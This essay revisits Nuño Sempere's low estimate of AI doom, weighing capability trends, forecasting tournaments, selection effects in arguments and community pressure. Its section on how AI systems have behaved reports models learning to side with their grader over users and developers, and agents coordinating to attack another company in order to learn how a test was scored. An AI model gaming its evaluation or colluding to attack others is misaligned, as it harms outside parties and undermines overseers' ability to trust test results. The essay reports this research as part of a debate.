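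Sempere's rule that unknown unknowns should push high probabilities towards 50% depends on dividing the future into doom and no doom. Someone equally ignorant who divides it into doom from AI, doom from something else and no doom would settle on 33% for AI. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided.

In October 2024, Sempere's own forecasting group published forecasts of which catastrophes might directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years (Samotsvety, 2024). Four forecasters also estimated the unknown unknowns, under the heading "the unexpected", which meant anything not on their list. Their answers ranged from 15% to 30% and averaged 21%. One of them had first thought such an event extremely likely, but lowered the estimate after seeing that the causes of death on that scale are essentially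 all diseases. These forecasters could anchor on history, but there is no similar record for AI doom. Unknown unknowns are therefore a reason to be less sure of 80%, but not a reason to move towards 50% in particular.

### Capabilities since the essay

Sempere did not think "AGI soon" was particularly likely, and his 40% for APS systems by 2070 now looks too low. METR, an independent evaluator, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the time horizon had been doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Three more years at that pace would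 add ten doublings and bring the time horizon to more than 13 working years.

Such an extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* points out that AI abilities are very uneven and that no settled science describes them, so a single length can hide a lot. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* warns that forecasters who extrapolate from tasks AI can already do will underestimate its impact, because most of the future gains should come from tasks it can't do yet. Time horizons bear only on when powerful AI will arrive, not on whether it will want anything dangerous.

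Outside forecasters still expect the most demanding milestones to take decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Someone who shared the experts' median and thought the milestone 80% likely this century would give it a 40% chance by 2050. Sempere gives the same probability for APS systems by 2070, which is an easier milestone because an APS system has to outperform the best humans at only some tasks.

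The MIRI researcher did better on timing, with a short median timeline for AGI, but is doing less well on how AI would get there. The researcher did not expect people to build AGI by giving GPT-style models more computing power and data, and would be "quite surprised" if all the core ideas behind the first AGI were more than six years old. In a January 2026 comment on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, fergusq argued that the only major innovation of the past decade was the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, and that almost everything else was incremental progress and scaling. The Transformer is now nine years old. Companies have also started to use reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a large scale to teach models to reason, which could count as a new idea or a new use of an old one.

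The researcher had also predicted "click" moments, when many abilities suddenly come together. A steady doubling of time horizons looks more like fast incremental progress, although an average can hide jumps in particular skills. Neither prediction has failed yet, because both were about AGI, and a new method could still appear before AGI arrives.

Self-improvement, one of the concerns Sempere thought might not carry over, has carried over in a modest form. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so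 outsiders can't check much of this. Doubling the pace is a real feedback loop, but it also illustrates Grace's point that such forces have a finite size.

### How AI systems have behaved

Sempere had found some comfort in the fact that deep learning systems do what their training reinforced. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Training can therefore reinforce the pursuit of reward itself, which is closer to AIXI than Sempere expected. Pursuing reward is still a long way from wanting world domination, which the experiment didn't test for.

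METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to attack another company during a test in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) presents recent incidents of this kind alongside the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Together, the incidents and that conclusion support Sempere's view that dangers will appear in milder forms first. The incidents also count against the hope that only hypothetical systems can strategise and deceive competently.

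There were signs of a reaction even before that attack. In Sentinel's newsletter for 20 April 2026, Sempere (2026) described concern over Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. The Bank of England was testing AI risks to the financial system, German banks were examining the risks of Mythos, and Donald Trump said there should be government safeguards on AI, including a kill switch for some agents. People have noticed some warning signs, but none of these responses is a way of preventing doom, which is what the MIRI researcher had asked for.

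### Economic effects so far

American economic figures look much more like Sempere's picture of a society that adapts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America (December 2026) in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune (December 2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off more than a million people a month.

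These figures are evidence against the idea that every large gain in AI capability quickly transforms the economy. They are weak evidence about AGI because they measure the effects of the systems companies use now. Slow productivity growth also doesn't rule out an industrial revolution. Economic historians usually estimate that British income per person grew by well under 1% a year in the decades around 1800.

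Sempere expected surprises to mostly delay AI, and events have since put that to at least one hard test. The same April newsletter described a war between the United States and Iran and the near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which threatened supplies of fuel and food. AI progress didn't visibly slow, though it might have been faster without the war. A large shock to the world economy evidently doesn't always delay AI for long.

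### Sempere's later views

Sempere doesn't seem to have published a new p(doom) since the essay, though he has kept writing about the questions behind it. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), he suspected that nobody had yet thought of the correct hypothesis about AI, and noted that MIRI in particular had failed to predict the rise of large language models. He also wrote that forecasters like himself may do badly over decades because they have learned to rely on "Things will change more slowly than you think", which is a good rule for short-term questions. That could help explain why his own timelines look too long.

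By October 2025 he was arguing on the EA Forum that AI could automate all human labour without learning from data as efficiently as people do, which would make a very large change easier to reach. Elsewhere on the forum he suggested that people with a very low p(doom) might "disagree with the frame" rather than fail to understand alignment.

On loss of control, Sempere remarked on Bluesky in September 2025 that Paraguay doesn't rule the world and yet does fine. A country can live well without being in charge, but Paraguay is a poor example, because a war with Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in the 1860s killed a large part of its population, and its neighbours at least had human needs and values. A few days later he wrote that it was very unclear how humans could avoid becoming obsolete "eventually over the epochs", so he seems to doubt the speed of the change more than its direction.

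The groups he works with have meanwhile forecast smaller and nearer disasters. In October 2024, Samotsvety put the chance of AI directly killing more than a million people in any one of the next ten years at about 10%, with individual answers from 1% to 40%. One forecaster reached 40% by giving superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within the decade, and a disaster on that scale a 70% chance if it did and a 20% chance if it didn't. The forecast can't be used as a p(doom), because it includes wars fought with AI and almost everyone could survive the events it covers. In April 2026, after discussing Mythos and other developments, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion in damage by April 2027.

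## Which arguments get made, and the pressure to accept them

Sempere also worried about the arguments that nobody had made, a point he thought packed "a whole lot of punch". A small, intelligent community had spent a long time building the case that AI is dangerous, and he knew of no community that had put as much effort into the case against. The first case might therefore seem stronger whether or not AI is dangerous.

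### Who stays to argue

Sempere quoted from a casual discussion in which Samotsvety forecasters compared the case for AI risk with Christian apologetics. Christian apologists, libertarians and Marxists tend to feel that they have answered every common objection. Often they have, because far more people work full time on defending Christianity, say, than on attacking it. Someone who thinks the chance of AI doom is one in a million has little reason to make a career of disputing it, and works on something else.

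The forecasters had in mind neuroscientists who doubt that ever larger networks will develop the relevant abilities, engineers who find progress in AI slow, and policy people who expect AI to be basically safe. If asked on the spot, these people would probably raise objections that AI risk researchers can answer, but they might have much better ones after years of work.

One caveat raised in the discussion was that defenders of evolution built up the same kind of resources against creationism, and they were right. So a lopsided stock of arguments doesn't show that a view is wrong, but it makes "I looked at the merits and my side clearly wins" much less convincing. It would be more relevant to know whether people move towards one side as they become better informed.

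Even that can mislead, as the economist Philip Trammell explained in a blog post Sempere links to. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who don't find them compelling enough drop out. The rest hear a second round that answers their remaining objections, and so on. How compelling an argument seems depends on its true strength plus some random error, so people drop out at different points and for different reasons.

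Suppose a case has five steps, 80% of the people who hear each step accept it, and those who reject a step stop listening. Out of 1,000 people, about 410 will hear the whole case, and 80% of those will believe it. Each skeptic has rejected a step that most people who heard it accepted, so most people who know the reply to a skeptic's objection will think the objection is wrong. But if all 1,000 had stayed to the end and judged each step in the same way, about two thirds would have rejected the conclusion.

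Sempere had heard some of the people most alarmed about AI say that every newcomer has a different reason for rejecting the case, so they can persuade anyone, but only by talking to each person individually. He thought that one should instead add up all the evidence for and against. Suppose there are ten independent objections, and each still cuts the odds of doom by a fifth after the best reply. Someone who starts at 50% would end up at 44% after considering one objection, and at about 10% after considering all ten. If the replies fully answer the objections, though, the estimate stays at 50%.

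The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn has pointed out that a movement can benefit from having some bad arguments early on. Bad arguments drive away critics who would otherwise have attacked the later arguments, much as an obviously dubious scam email gets replies from only the most trusting people. This can happen without anyone intending it.

How much this should lower someone's estimate of the risk depends on how easily people could have built a strong-looking case for a danger that isn't real. Suppose someone starts at 10%. If a strong-looking case would appear 90% of the time when the risk is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, seeing one should raise their estimate to 50%. If one-sided effort would produce such a case 60% of the time even when the risk isn't real, their estimate should rise only to 14%.

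The discount removes most of the increase but never takes the estimate below its starting point. A selection effect is therefore a reason to stay near 10% for someone who already had a reason to start there. Selection effects also matter much less when the evidence is hard to produce by effort alone. For example, biologists' one-sided enthusiasm for evolution isn't a problem, because arguing for evolution doesn't produce fossils.

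### MIRI's incentives

The MIRI researcher thought selection effects were "nontrivial but minor". The researcher said people had probably put more effort into looking for arguments against AI risk than arguments for it, but that this was the shallow effort of trying to win an argument at the water cooler. The researcher also thought rationalists and EAs were much more inclined than apologists to look for flaws in their own arguments.

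Searching for arguments also has diminishing returns. After decades of debate, a tenfold difference in effort matters less, because the thousandth new argument is unlikely to be as important as the tenth. This is a good reply if both sides have searched thoroughly. But if the search for counterarguments has been shallow, as the researcher conceded, the best ones may not have been found yet, and diminishing returns are a reason to look for them.

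The researcher thought the strongest selection effect worked in the opposite direction, against arguments for AI risk. Machine learning researchers are the experts outsiders would most naturally trust, and they far outnumber people working on AI risk. They have financial and social reasons to say their field isn't dangerous. They also have reasons to avoid the subject, and those who do resemble the people who leave early in Trammell's account.

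Sempere answered that the researcher worked in communications at MIRI, while nobody worked for a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". The researcher pointed to their own 2018 list of reasons for hope. Another commenter thought one post didn't count for much against everything MIRI had written about the dangers. The researcher replied that a raw count shows nothing, because people who believe a risk is extreme will write more about the danger than about reasons for hope. The researcher added that one needs some account of why they came to believe it.

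According to the researcher, MIRI was founded to bring about AGI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky concluded within a few years that AGI was dangerous, although the people around him were enthusiastic about technology. MIRI's first big donor, Peter Thiel, liked its optimism and stopped giving when he decided it had become too gloomy. This history is good evidence that MIRI's founders weren't paid to be pessimists. It's weaker evidence about the people who joined later, when an interest in AI risk had become a reason to apply.

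Sempere said that a group can end up with a one-sided collection of arguments even if every member is honest, just as no conspiracy is needed to explain why there are so many medieval proofs of God. He did not accuse MIRI of hiding arguments.

The researcher warned Sempere against reasoning that would leave no one able to make a credible case for a high estimate. Under that reasoning, people who give more arguments for doom than for hope are filtering the evidence, and people who give equal numbers can't really think doom is likely. Sempere replied that one can't simply ignore the filtering, but that strong evidence would still change his mind, meaning experiments, mathematical proofs, very compelling arguments and his own observations. Fuzzier arguments would move him much less. He could also accept that people sincerely held high estimates without feeling he had to defer to them.

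This gets him out of the trap, but evidence for AI doom may not be able to meet his standard in time. A commenter pointed out that nobody can test for AI doom experimentally, short of a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and asked whether people had ever accepted a risk without such evidence. Sempere suggested nuclear annihilation, which nobody has seen happen, though nuclear bombs exist and one can imagine somebody bombing the largest cities in order. The commenter thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already provided that evidence. There is no evidence so clear for AI doom, so Sempere's standard probably makes him slow to accept real dangers as well as false ones.

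### Camps, workshops and the Bay Area

Sempere noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often came to think AI was riskier. He suspected that leaders of the movement there treated short timelines and high estimates of doom as the rational views, and that this rewarded people for being persuaded. He felt pressure in his own circle to accept that Soares had refuted Carlsmith's method, rather than give the objection only some weight.

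There are more innocent explanations. People who move to the Bay Area to work on AI may already be growing more worried, and they meet others who know a lot about the subject. The MIRI researcher thought the pressure against taking AI risk seriously was stronger in the rest of society. The researcher had also found the idea of AI killing everyone very weird, and had needed time, concrete scenarios and people to discuss them with to weigh it properly. Sempere replied that a community can learn to resist ordinary social pressure and still be vulnerable on the topic it cares about most.

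At the summer camp ESPR, Sempere was disturbed by how much more receptive people became to strange ideas when they spent long periods away from their normal lives. Such isolation makes people more likely to accept false beliefs as well as true ones.

Sempere also quoted a Facebook comment by a CFAR cofounder who had since left. The cofounder alleged that the workshops were less about better thinking than about impressing people, and that they aimed, usually deliberately and covertly, to make participants afraid of AI and perhaps recruit them to projects like MIRI's. CFAR allegedly organised the workshops so that participants would be less likely to notice this and object.

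The MIRI researcher, however, had attended CFAR workshops in 2013 and 2018, and neither had seemed dishonest. The researcher had heard conflicting stories about CFAR, thought the allegation was realistic but some of its details were a stretch, and wanted to hear from other early staff. Another commenter had found CFAR useful and thought its main problem was amateurish management. After an ESPR instructor contacted him, Sempere added a note saying that, since separating from CFAR, the camp had been trying to fix the problems he described.

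Sempere drew a general lesson he called "updating on virtue", which means giving more or less weight to people's arguments depending on how honest and careful they seem. Whether this is reasonable depends on what a listener takes on trust. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it, but people at a workshop usually rely on the organisers to report the facts accurately and mention the best objections. If the organisers would have presented the same arguments whether or not the risk was real, their choice of arguments isn't evidence of the risk.

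Bad motives for making a claim aren't evidence that the claim is false. A student who arrives at a camp with a 5% estimate of existential risk from AI, leaves with 40% and then discovers that the organisers were manipulative should move back towards 5%, but not below it. Someone who reached 40% without meeting the organisers has no reason to change their estimate. Sempere accepted much of this, describing his downward adjustment as personal and saying he didn't necessarily expect it to generalise.

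### Deferring at a discount

People who can't evaluate all the arguments themselves have to decide how far to trust those who have. The 80,000 Hours staff member whose estimate was near 5%, and who partly deferred to worried experts "at a discount", saw that this could reward exaggeration. If listeners halve every number they hear, someone who believes 40% has to say 80% to convey that, and listeners who realise this will discount more. The commenter who thought 5% often just means "can't rule it out" accepted that the incentive could exist but saw no sign that people were acting on it.

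Deference can also make a claim look better supported than it is. A commenter asked 80,000 Hours for evidence behind a sentence saying that "many experts now think" current methods could lead to transformative AI, since "now" implied that the number was growing. Someone senior at Anthropic wanted to keep the sentence anyway, and it stayed in without a source. Its writer later explained that he had also relied on surveys and conversations with other experts, and hadn't thought the claim strong enough to need more support. Even the commenter thought it was probably true. But a reader who met someone at Anthropic with the same opinion could easily have counted that opinion as independent confirmation.

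*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a way to separate "5% likely" from "can't rule it out". If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence that a star will come up covers one side in six, a share Lohn calls "belief". A star is possible on four sides in six, the one you saw and the three still hidden, and this share is its "plausibility". Going only by the sides you have seen, the probability of a star is one in three.

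The same calculation can give 5% for people with very different evidence. One person might be 5% certain of doom and 95% certain of survival. Another might have evidence worth 0.1% for doom and 1.9% for survival, and be ignorant about the remaining 98%. Both would say 5%, but for the second person the plausibility of doom is 98.1%. If many estimates near 5% are of the second kind, people can't average them as if they measured the same thing.

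### Whether the arguments change minds

If Trammell's account fits AI risk, many skeptics should remain unconvinced after hearing the whole case, whereas if their skepticism comes mostly from knowing little about the subject, they should become more worried as they learn more. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project that comes close to testing this. The project, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debating, the median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned expert 31.

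The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

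The skeptics stayed for the whole case and still rejected it, which supports Trammell. But the concerned group also heard the skeptics out and still thought the risk was at least a hundred times higher than the skeptics did. Nine superforecasters and two experts did not find a decisive argument against AI risk in eight weeks, if one exists. The organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, so the result may not apply to people who haven't made up their minds.

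The groups were much closer on some other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. But the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the skeptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Sempere's position is similar.

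In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters in the larger forecasting tournament of 2022 also failed to materially change each other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their existing views because nobody would soon find out who was right. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Anyone who makes that mistake about their own friends will feel more pressure to agree than exists.

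Such stubbornness may be unusual even among opponents who agree to work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in these collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Most of those scholars could run an experiment to help settle their disagreement.

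Sempere also wanted to know what people in industry had concluded from working with advanced AI, but he worried that the safety community had already influenced them. One commenter thought it very significant that so many of Google's engineers, who probably understood AI software better than most safety researchers, weren't concerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence from a survey of 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those contacted. Asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The industry group had fewer than twenty people. On average, they still agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

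Many of the experts didn't know the arguments well. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. It could equally be that people who find the risk implausible don't bother to read about it. The correlation is also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

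Field also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: three warnings about advanced technology and, as a control, a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. The warnings had no statistically significant effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for serious study.

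A live talk seems more persuasive, at least to newcomers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after Soares, by then MIRI's president, presented the case for doom and answered questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the mean estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies faced little outside interference, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

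The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Still, together with the forecasting projects, the survey suggests that the arguments mostly sway people who are new to them. Both Sempere and the MIRI researcher would expect this, because a practised advocate will probably make a newcomer more worried, whether or not the advocate's case is sound.
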